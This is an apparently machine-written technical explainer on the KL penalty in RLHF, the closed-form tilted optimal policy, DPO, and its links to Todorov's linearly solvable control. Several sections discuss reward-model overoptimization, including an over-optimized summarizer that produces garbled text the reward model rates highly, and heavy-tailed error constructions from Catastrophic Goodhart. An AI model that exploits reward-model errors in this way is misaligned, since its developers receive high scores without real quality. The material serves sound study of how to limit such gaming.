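# Closed-form KL-optimal policies and direct preference optimization

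## Preference training and the KL penalty

Preference training adjusts a language model using human judgments about which of two responses is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first use the judgments to train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Because the scores are imperfect, developers also add a KL penalty, which reduces the language model's reward as it moves away from its starting version. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

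The penalized problem has a closed-form solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) to train on human judgments without a separate reward model. DPO spread quickly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant. The penalty comes from the older method, where it served a fairly specific purpose.

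### Language models as policies

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model writes that sequence one time in a hundred.

In reinforcement learning, or machine learning by trial and reward, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in a situation. Here the situation is the prompt x and the action is the complete response y, so the policy π(y|x) is the probability of responding to x with y. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes this as a contextual bandit problem, which ends after one action and one reward. Much software instead counts each token as an action, but the theory is simpler with whole responses.

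The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, so π and π_ref are identical at the first step and only π changes after that.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

The human data consist of triples (x, y_w, y_l): a prompt, the response a labeler preferred, and the response the labeler rejected. (The subscripts stand for "win" and "lose".) In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried asking for marks out of ten, which might seem to yield more information per question. They gave this up because good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their marks drifted during training as they got used to the model's changing output. Labelers found it easier to be consistent when picking the best of several responses.

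To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a reward r(x,y), a single number, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

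The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For a reward gap of 1, σ(1) = 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73, so people prefer the better response 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 1 means odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

This formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. No finite difference makes a preference certain, so if one response wins every comparison in the data, the best-fitting difference is infinite.

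The model is also a simplification. It leaves no room for cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it treats disagreement between labelers as noise around one shared reward. There is plenty of disagreement to treat. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. (The match with the 73% above is a coincidence. Two people who each independently had a 73% chance of choosing the same response would agree only 61% of the time.)

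### The three stages

Ziegler and colleagues built the original version of RLHF for language models and used it for tasks such as continuing a story in a cheerful style. InstructGPT extended it to general instructions, and its three-stage procedure became the template for later work.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Labelers write good responses, and the developers train a pretrained model to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts here. The resulting model usually serves as π_ref.

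2. Fitting the reward model. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt. For InstructGPT they ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), which is the Bradley–Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood. A pair that the reward model orders correctly with a gap of 1 adds 0.31 to this loss, and a pair that it orders wrongly by the same gap adds 1.31.

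3. Reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability toward the responses that did well.

The third stage pursues this objective:

maximize E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E[r(x,y)] is the expected reward over prompts from the dataset and responses drawn from π. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref. A large β keeps the policy close to π_ref, and when β is zero the objective is just the expected reward.

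Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to that of GPT-3, its base model, 85% of the time. The same three stages and objective still appear in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

### KL divergence and its direction

For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence of π from π_ref is the average, over responses sampled from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

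It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping the two policies changes the answer. Suppose that only two responses exist, one ordinary and one odd. The reference gives the ordinary one 99% and the odd one 1%, and training moves the policy to 50% each. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5·log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats

KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.99·log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01·log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

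The table also includes two opposite cases, in which the policy shifts probability away from a response that the reference produces half the time.

| Reference | Policy | KL(π‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 50% / 50% | 100% / 0% | 0.69 | infinite |

RLHF uses the first direction, KL(π‖π_ref), which the literature calls the reverse KL. It heavily penalizes outputs that the reference would almost never produce, and the penalty is infinite for outputs to which the reference assigns zero probability. The penalty for dropping outputs that the reference often produces is small. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), has the opposite bias. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses the standard labels, calling the forward direction "mode-covering", because it penalizes missing anything the reference supports, and the reverse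 direction more "mode-seeking".

The reverse KL is also practical to estimate because, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out, it is an expectation under the policy being trained, so the policy's own samples suffice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) subtracted β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] from the reward of each sampled summary. The expected value of this term under the policy is exactly the KL penalty.

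With β at 0.1, the penalty for a response that has become 1,000 times more probable than under the reference is 0.1 × log 1000, or about 0.69 units of reward. On the Bradley–Terry scale, people prefer a response with a 0.69 advantage in reward two times in three. The penalty therefore allows very large changes in probability for fairly modest gains in reward. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a target, which was 10 nats for the cheerful stories. At 10 nats, a typical sampled response is about 22,000 times more probable than it was at the start (e^10, the geometric mean).

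### Overoptimization

A reward model only approximates human judgment, so optimizing a policy too far against it can lead to overoptimization, in which the model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In the paper's experiments, true quality typically rose at first and fell later.

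The usual explanation is that the comparisons used to train a reward model cover a limited range of text. For InstructGPT, most of them were between responses from supervised models. The reward model's scores are decent within that range but closer to guesses outside it. Some of those guesses are far too high, and an optimizer that searches for high scores will find them. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimized one summarizer against its reward model. Given a post about a broken fridge, it produced a summary that began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended with a plea for help. The reward model gave summaries like this high scores.

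A well-behaved reference model would almost never write that sentence, which is why the KL penalty looked like the right tool. The penalty is largest for text that is improbable under π_ref, which is roughly the text on which nobody has checked the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward is valid, and the InstructGPT developers added theirs explicitly to limit overoptimization. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring response. In the story task, labelers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that optimizing the reward model without a penalty makes the output less coherent.

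However, KL divergence measures change in probability, not the reward model's error. It tracks that error when the mistakes occur in unusual text, but may not when they occur in ordinary text. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model was biased toward long summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while humans preferred it 76% of the time. A somewhat long summary is ordinary text, so the penalty on it is small. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like stopping training early.

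### Offline and on-policy training

The third stage of RLHF is on-policy, meaning that at each step the current policy generates new responses and is trained on them. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, often collected from a different model, and the policy generates no responses during training. DPO in its original form is offline.

This is a separate question from whether humans keep supplying new labels. Ziegler and colleagues compared training in which labelers kept judging the latest policy's output with training in which they judged only the original model's output. Fresh labels helped with summarization but made little difference to the style tasks. Even without fresh labels, the policy kept generating responses and the reward model kept scoring them. Training used 2 million responses but at most 60,000 human labels. The reward model extends a small number of human judgments to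 text that no human has seen. This is a large part of its purpose, but it also causes trouble because the extended judgments can be wrong.

In on-policy training, if an odd response becomes more probable, it soon appears among the samples, where the reward model scores it and the KL term penalizes it. An offline method lacks this feedback because it doesn't sample from the current policy. For the same reason, it can't estimate KL(π‖π_ref) in the usual way, by averaging over those samples. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead uses the forward KL, which needs only samples from the reference policy, and a dataset generated by that policy already contains them.

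DPO is derived from the same penalized objective as the third stage of RLHF, and its formula keeps both β and π_ref, but it drops the separate reward model and the sampling. The penalty was originally meant to keep the policy within the region where that reward model could be trusted, which raises the question of what the penalty still does in DPO.

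## The exponential-tilting solution, from control theory to language models

The third stage of RLHF looks for the policy with the highest expected reward minus β·KL(π‖π_ref). Developers search for it by training. If a policy could be any probability distribution at all, a formula would give the answer directly:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(r(x,y)/β), which is larger for better responses. Dividing each product by their total, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. Z(x) is the partition function, a term from physics.

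### Deriving the optimum

Rafailov and colleagues give a short derivation in an appendix to the DPO paper. For one prompt, the objective is a single average over responses drawn from π:

E[r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x). When this replaces the reward in the average, π_ref cancels:

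E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference policy and the reward, but not on π, so π affects only the last term. The KL divergence in that term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, and its score is β·log Z(x).

Any other policy falls short of that score by exactly β·KL(π‖π*). This matters because a network may not be able to represent π*. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that maximizing the penalized reward within a restricted family of policies is the same as finding the policy in that family with the smallest reverse KL from π*.

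Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, and β is 1.

| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref·exp(reward) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.433 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.096 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.471 |
| Total | 1 | | Z = 3.137 | 1 |

Expected reward rises from 0.9 under the reference to 1.375 under π*, at a KL divergence of 0.232 nats. The net score is 1.143, which is log 3.137, as the identity requires. A policy that always answered C would get a reward of 2, but its divergence would be log 5, or 1.609, so its net score would be only 0.39, lower than the reference's 0.9.

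The answer depends heavily on β. The probability of C rises from 0.2 to only 0.223 when β is 10, but to 0.9999 when β is 0.1.

The formula is perhaps easiest to understand through the odds between two responses:

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

When β is 1, the last factor is the Bradley–Terry odds that a person prefers A to B, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds by the human odds. In the example, the reference favors A over B by 5 to 3, people favor it by 2.7 to 1, and π* favors it by 4.5 to 1. When β is 0.1, the human odds are raised to the tenth power, so a fairly mild preference of 2.7 to 1 becomes a factor of 22,000.

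When two responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the relative odds they had under the reference policy. It assigns zero probability to any response the reference policy could never produce, however high the reward.

### Control with a KL cost

The same trick works for sequences of decisions. These are usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which a system moves from state to state, a controller picks an action in each state, and every step has a cost. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) instead lets the controller directly choose the probabilities of the next state.

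The problem has three ingredients:

- The passive dynamics p(s'|s) are the probabilities of moving from state s to state s' when nobody intervenes.
- The state cost q(s) measures how undesirable it is to be in state s.
- The control cost is KL(u‖p), where u(s'|s) are the probabilities that the controller chooses instead.

Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) explain in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* that without the control cost, the controller would simply send the system to the lowest-cost state every time. As in RLHF, the KL term also forbids any move that the passive dynamics rule out (Guan, Raginsky and Willett, 2014, *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost*).

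Todorov interprets the control cost financially. Before each move, the controller sets a price of log(u/p) for every possible next state, then pays the price of the state that occurs. The price is positive for states the controller has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. The average payment is the KL divergence.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the simplest case with a coin toss. Heads has a cost of 1, tails has a cost of 0, and the passive dynamics are a fair coin. The optimal controller biases the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time, which follows from the tilting formula with cost as negative reward: 0.5·e^(−1) / (0.5·e^(−1) + 0.5) ≈ 0.27. Forcing tails every time would incur a control cost of log 2 ≈ 0.69, more than the average cost of 0.5 from leaving the coin fair.

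With many steps, the controller has to weigh future costs too. Let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s onward. It satisfies the Bellman equation, the basic equation of sequential decision-making:

v(s) = q(s) + min over u of { KL(u‖p) + E_u[v(s')] }

This is usually awkward to solve, because the unknown v appears on both sides with a minimization in between. Todorov's way around it was to work with the desirability z(s) = exp(−v(s)), which is high where future costs are low. Since v = −log z, the control cost and the future cost are now both averages of logarithms, and they combine into one:

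KL(u‖p) + E_u[v(s')] = E_u[log( u(s'|s) / (p(s'|s)·z(s')) )]

The right-hand side would be the KL divergence of u from p·z, except that p·z doesn't add up to one. Dividing p·z by its total, G(s) = Σ p(s'|s)·z(s'), fixes this and leaves a constant behind:

KL(u‖p) + E_u[v(s')] = KL(u‖pz/G) − log G(s)

As in the one-step case, the minimum is where the divergence vanishes. The optimal dynamics are u*(s'|s) = p(s'|s)·z(s')/G(s), the passive dynamics tilted toward desirable states. Neu and Gómez (2017), in *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, put the step in one line: the minimum over u equals −log E_p[exp(−v(s'))]. An average under the passive dynamics has taken the place of the search over u. What remains is v(s) = q(s) − log G(s), and exponentiating both sides removes the logarithm:

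z(s) = exp(−q(s)) · Σ p(s'|s)·z(s')

In matrix form this is z = e^(−q)·Pz. Because q and P are known, the equation is linear in the unknown desirabilities z, which is why the problem is called a linearly solvable MDP.

Linear equations take little computation to solve. According to Todorov, solving his whole problem takes about half the work of one round of policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. He tested the linear method on a map of the internet with 190,914 routers, looking for the shortest path from each router to a destination. It ran about five times faster than conventional dynamic programming, and rounding its answers down gave the correct length for every path.

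Substituting the linear equation into itself, step after step, gives another expression for desirability:

z(s) = E_p[exp(−total state cost until the end)]

The average is over paths the system takes when nobody controls it, so in principle one can learn to control the system optimally by watching it run uncontrolled.

The framework requires that the controller be able to choose any distribution over the next states that the passive dynamics allow. Todorov considered this a significant limitation for physical systems. For example, a gust of wind can push a vehicle in directions that its motors can't.

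### Text generation as a linearly solvable problem

This difficulty does not arise for language models. If a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far (a prefix), each token leads to its own next state, so choosing probabilities for tokens is the same as choosing probabilities for next states. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the same one-to-one match between actions and next states to model movement through mazes.

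| Control problem | Text generation |
|---|---|
| State s | Prompt and tokens so far |
| Passive dynamics p | Next-token probabilities under π_ref |
| Controlled dynamics u | Next-token probabilities under π |
| State cost q | −r/β for a complete response, zero before that |
| Desirability z | Expected exp(r/β) if π_ref finishes the response |

The costs also match. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the KL divergence between two policies over whole responses is the expected sum of their token-by-token divergences. Penalizing each token's divergence is therefore equivalent to penalizing the whole response's.

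Responses have an end, so the linear equation can start there and work backwards. A complete response has z = exp(r/β). The desirability of a prefix is the average of z over possible next tokens, weighted by π_ref, and the desirability of the bare prompt is Z(x). The optimal policy picks tokens by the rule

π*(token|prefix) = π_ref(token|prefix) · z(prefix + token) / z(prefix)

To check this on the example, suppose that responses A and B both begin with "Yes" and C begins with "No". The reference writes "Yes" with probability 0.8, and then continues to A with probability 0.625 and B with probability 0.375. The desirabilities are

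z(Yes) = 0.625·e + 0.375·1 = 2.074

z(No) = e² = 7.389

z(prompt) = 0.8·2.074 + 0.2·7.389 = 3.137

The last figure is the same Z as before. The optimal probability of "Yes" is 0.8·2.074/3.137 = 0.529, and the probability of A after "Yes" is 0.625·e/2.074 = 0.819. Multiplying the two gives 0.433, the same probability the whole-response formula gave for A.

Because z averages the exponentials, the value of the prefix "Yes" is log 2.074 = 0.729, which is higher than the average reward after "Yes", 0.625. The extra 0.104 arises because the policy can favor A over B at the second token. Tilting the first token by exp(0.625) would give "Yes" a probability of 0.503, which is too low.

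### Reading DPO as a token-level Q-function

In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the expected total future reward from taking an action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. A value function V gives the expected total from acting optimally starting in that state. Both are called "soft" when they include the KL penalty. For text, the soft value of a prefix is V*(prefix) = β·log z(prefix).

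Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used these ideas in *From r to Q* to rederive DPO at the level of tokens. This resolved a mismatch between PPO, which optimizes a policy token by token, and the original derivation of DPO, which treats a whole response as one action.

A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, then exponentiates and normalizes the logits to get probabilities. Optimal soft Q-values turn into the optimal policy in the same way, once they include the reference's log-probabilities. The logits of any language model are therefore the optimal Q-values for some reward function, though perhaps a strange one. DPO adjusts the logits until the corresponding reward fits the human comparisons.

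The score that DPO uses as a reward, β·log(π/π_ref), also splits into one term per token. At the optimum, when reward arrives only at the end, each term before the last is

β·log[π*(token|prefix)/π_ref(token|prefix)] = V*(prefix + token) − V*(prefix)

For the last token, the response's reward replaces V*(prefix + token). Each term is the token's advantage, or how much it raises or lowers the value. In the example, "Yes" has an advantage of 0.729 − 1.143 = −0.414, because it gives up the chance of C. Continuing to A then has an advantage of 1 − 0.729 = +0.271. The total for A is −0.143, which equals its reward minus log Z (1 − 1.143).

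For any policy, however it was trained, a response's log-ratio is trivially the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. The substantive claim is that these token log-ratios measure advantages, which holds exactly only at the optimum. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model trained on limited data assigns credit to the right tokens.

The evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from a qualitative check on a few examples. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter summarizer with DPO, then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. Both errors stood out in the token scores, which changed little elsewhere, even though the training labels covered only whole summaries.

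A second test used beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses at each step. According to the theory, searching for the most probable text under π* is the same as searching for the highest penalized reward. Keeping five candidates raised the summarizer's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes further methods built on the token-level view, including a variant called token-level DPO.

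### Where the formula came from

The tilting formula is far older than any of these papers. In statistical mechanics, a system held at a fixed temperature settles into the distribution that minimizes average energy minus temperature times entropy. The solution, which goes back to J. Willard Gibbs around 1900, gives each state a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). Replace energy with negative reward and measure entropy relative to π_ref, and this Gibbs variational principle yields the optimal policy, with β as the temperature. (Confusingly, physicists use β for the inverse of temperature.)

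The idea of linearizing a control problem by exponentiating predates Todorov. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* traces it to Fleming and Soner's work in control theory. Todorov credits Fleming and Mitter (1982) and Kappen (2005) with earlier results for systems that evolve continuously. He claims novelty for the discrete version, which is the one that fits text.

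Korbak and colleagues trace the KL penalty used with language models from Todorov and Kappen's work on control theory to Natasha Jaques and coauthors, who used it from 2017 to fine-tune sequence models, and then to Ziegler and colleagues' original RLHF work. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the optimal policy only briefly, with no derivation or reference, so Korbak and colleagues supplied a proof.

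The DPO paper reached this solution by a somewhat different route. Rafailov and colleagues cite Jaques for the objective but four other works for its solution. Two come from robotics and reinforcement learning: Peters and Schaal's reward-weighted regression (2007) and Peng and coauthors' advantage-weighted regression (2019), which train a policy to imitate past actions while giving more weight to the successful ones. The other two, by Korbak and colleagues and by Go and coauthors (2023), are about language models. The DPO paper cites neither Todorov nor Kappen. Its statement of author contributions also suggests a route through weighted regression, since it credits Archit Sharma with starting the discussion of that method as an alternative to PPO.

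DPO shares a formula with linearly solvable control, but it is not an application of Todorov's method. The token-level connection came later.

### The optimal policy as a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of the evidence and renormalizes to get a posterior. The tilting formula has the same form. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. Training with the KL penalty is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the closest member. β sets how much the evidence counts. Halving β squares exp(r/β), as if the same evidence had arrived twice. In the three-response example, this raises the probability of C from 0.471 to 0.732.

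Todorov had noticed a similar duality in control, with the passive dynamics as the prior. Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that without the penalty, the policy would collapse onto the single best response even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration, which they regard as a flaw in the objective itself. They also point out that methods which minimize a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work about as well, so they attribute the performance to minimizing the divergence.

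The case is weaker for tasks like translation, where someone may want just one good output and always giving the best one seems fine. Korbak and colleagues concede that there is an argument for this, but reply that a full distribution lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. They also admit that their view offers little help in choosing β and doesn't explain why reward in one set of RLHF experiments grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the equivalence holds for training that has converged, so it only suggests what happens in real training runs.

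The Bayesian view is probably most useful because it separates choosing a target policy from reaching it. Training can fail because π* is a bad policy, for example when the reward model makes mistakes, or because the trained network ends up far from π*. A closer approximation helps only with the second problem, since even an exact posterior is wrong if the evidence is wrong.

Rejection sampling is one way to sample from the target π* without training. It draws a response from π_ref, accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise tries again. The accepted responses follow π* exactly. This takes 2.4 attempts on average in the example, but it could take an enormous number with real text.

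### Why Z is out of reach for text

Computing Z(x) exactly means summing a term for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, and the reward model would have to score each one. Todorov's linear solver doesn't help, because it needs a list of the states, and here every prefix is a state.

The obvious alternative, estimating Z by sampling, can give a value that is far too low. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from π_ref, and the exponential can give nearly all the weight to responses that almost never turn up. Suppose β is 0.1 and one response in a million has a reward 3 units above all the others, which are equal. That response counts e^30, or about 10 trillion, times as much as an ordinary one, so it makes Z about 10 million times larger than it would otherwise be. A thousand samples will miss it 99.9% of the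 time, and the error can't be detected from the samples.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the formula as hard to use in practice, because even estimating Z takes a lot of computation. PPO doesn't need Z, since β·log Z(x) is the same for every policy and doesn't affect which way to adjust the network. DPO doesn't need it either, because Z(x) is the same for both responses in a comparison and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

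## What the KL penalty protects against when the reward model is explicit

The tilting formula gives the optimal policy for whatever reward it uses, even if that reward is wrong. Let e(x,y) be the reward model's error, defined as its score for a response minus the true reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimal policy for the flawed score is the optimal policy for the true reward, tilted again by the factor exp(e/β). With β = 0.1, a response that the reward model overrates by 0.5 becomes exp(5), or about 150, times too probable relative to a correctly scored one.

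The KL penalty limits this damage because a policy has to move away from the reference to exploit errors that the reference rarely triggers. It helps to ask how much error a policy can exploit at a given KL divergence from the reference, measured in nats.

### The KL budget

The quantity to limit is E_π[e], the average amount by which the reward model overrates the policy's own responses. The previous section's identity for the penalized objective holds for any function in place of the reward. Put the error e in that place, replace β with 1/λ for any positive number λ, and drop the final KL term, which can only lower the total. The result is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality:

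E_π[e] ≤ (KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λe)]) / λ

Apart from the KL divergence, everything on the right depends on how errors are distributed among the reference policy's responses. Suppose that under π_ref the errors have mean zero and are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which means that log E_ref[exp(λe)] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ. Roughly speaking, extreme errors are then no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. (The mean-zero condition costs nothing, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the optimal policy.) The inequality becomes

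E_π[e] ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2

The first term falls as λ rises and the second grows. Their sum is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives

E_π[e] ≤ σ·√(2·KL)

For example, let σ be 0.5 and the KL divergence 8 nats. The best λ is 8, each term equals 1, and the average error can be at most 2. If the reward model's average score rose by 5 during training, the true reward rose by at least 3. If the score rose by only 2, the true reward may not have risen. An error of 2 is substantial, since people prefer a response whose true reward is higher by 2 about 88% of the time. The error bound grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so halving the bound requires cutting the divergence to a quarter, or 2 nats.

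*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same inequality for the reward itself. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference, no algorithm can raise it by more than σ·√(2·KL). If the reward has somewhat heavier (sub-gamma) tails, the limit gains an extra term proportional to KL.

In the worst case, a policy uses its whole KL budget to increase the reward model's error. Ordinary training instead increases the score, which partly reflects true reward. Suppose true reward and error are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. At 8 nats, the tilted policy then raises true reward by 3.58 and error by 0.89, a ratio of 4 to 1, which is the ratio of their variances. The score therefore overestimates true reward, an effect Gao and colleagues call regressional Goodhart. This effect can't by itself make true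 reward fall. True reward can fall only if the errors are related to quality or grow once the policy leaves familiar text.

The inequality covers every policy, even one that somebody found by searching exhaustively for the reward model's mistakes. Its weak point is σ, which is hard to measure. Suppose the reward model is perfect except that it overrates one response in a million by 100. The standard deviation of the error is only 0.1, and a thousand samples from the reference would almost certainly show no error at all. Yet a policy can give that response half the time at a cost of 6.2 nats, for an average error of 50. Plugging 0.1 into the formula would have promised an average error below 0.36. The correct sub-Gaussian parameter for this distribution is about 19, because the parameter has to account for the rare case. (A budget measured in chi-squared divergence needs only the variance,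 which is one attraction of that alternative.)

Developers can also reduce the reward errors by averaging several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with n models, the resulting policy's true reward approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average. Averaging would not remove a bias that all the models share, such as scoring long summaries too highly.

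### Why the reward needs a limit

The budget inequality takes the KL divergence as given, but β alone doesn't determine it. β sets the penalty per nat, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any number of nats. Using β to bound the divergence therefore requires a bound on the reward.

Suppose that the rewards for a prompt all lie within a range R, so that the best and worst responses differ by at most R. The tilted policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z. Since Z is an average of the same exponentials, it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Therefore

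exp(−R/β) ≤ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(R/β)

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most R/β.

A second argument for this limit also covers imperfectly trained policies. If a policy does at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective, its gain in reward is at least β·KL and at most R. For the optimal policy, Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain is exactly β times the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, these divergences are 0.232 and 0.243, which add up to the gain of 0.475.

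A second limit is tighter when β is large. By the tilting formula,

KL(π*‖π_ref) = E_π*[r]/β − log Z

The reference is the optimal policy tilted back by exp(−r/β), so 1/Z equals the average of exp(−r/β) under π*. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random variables, limits the logarithm of that average to −E_π*[r]/β + R²/(8β²). The two terms in E_π*[r] cancel, leaving

KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ R²/(8β²)

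In the three-response example, R is 2, so this limit is 0.5 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.232 nats. The table shows both limits for a reward with a range of 4, and the average error they allow when σ is 0.5.

| β | R/β | R²/(8β²) | Maximum KL | Maximum average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 200 | 40 | 4.5 |

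At β = 0.1, the allowed error exceeds the range of the reward, so the guarantee is useless. Actual divergences are often well below these limits, and developers can measure them during training, but then the protection comes from monitoring the KL divergence rather than from β.

Reward models usually have an unbounded range because, as Mroueh points out, they end in a linear layer, which can output any number. The training data don't impose a limit either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry training captures which response people prefer but not by how much, so the error can grow without limit even when the training loss is at its minimum. Developers can clip the scores or squash them into an interval, which gives R a fixed value.

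The reward also has to stay fixed during training. If its range can grow as the policy changes, as the range of DPO's implicit reward can, no choice of β caps the divergence in advance.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A small KL divergence offers no protection for some distributions of reward-model error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls off more slowly than any exponential. For these errors, E_ref[exp(λe)] is infinite for every positive λ, so the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives no upper bound on the expected error under the trained policy.

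Their proof constructs a bad policy that copies the reference, except that it raises the chance of an error above some threshold t to c/t, where c is the desired increase in average error. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ under the reference and the threshold is 10,000, the policy raises the probability of exceeding it from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. Those errors average 15,000, so the average error goes up by 15. The policy behaves exactly like the reference 99.9% of the time, so the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats and true quality hardly changes. A higher threshold makes the divergence even smaller.

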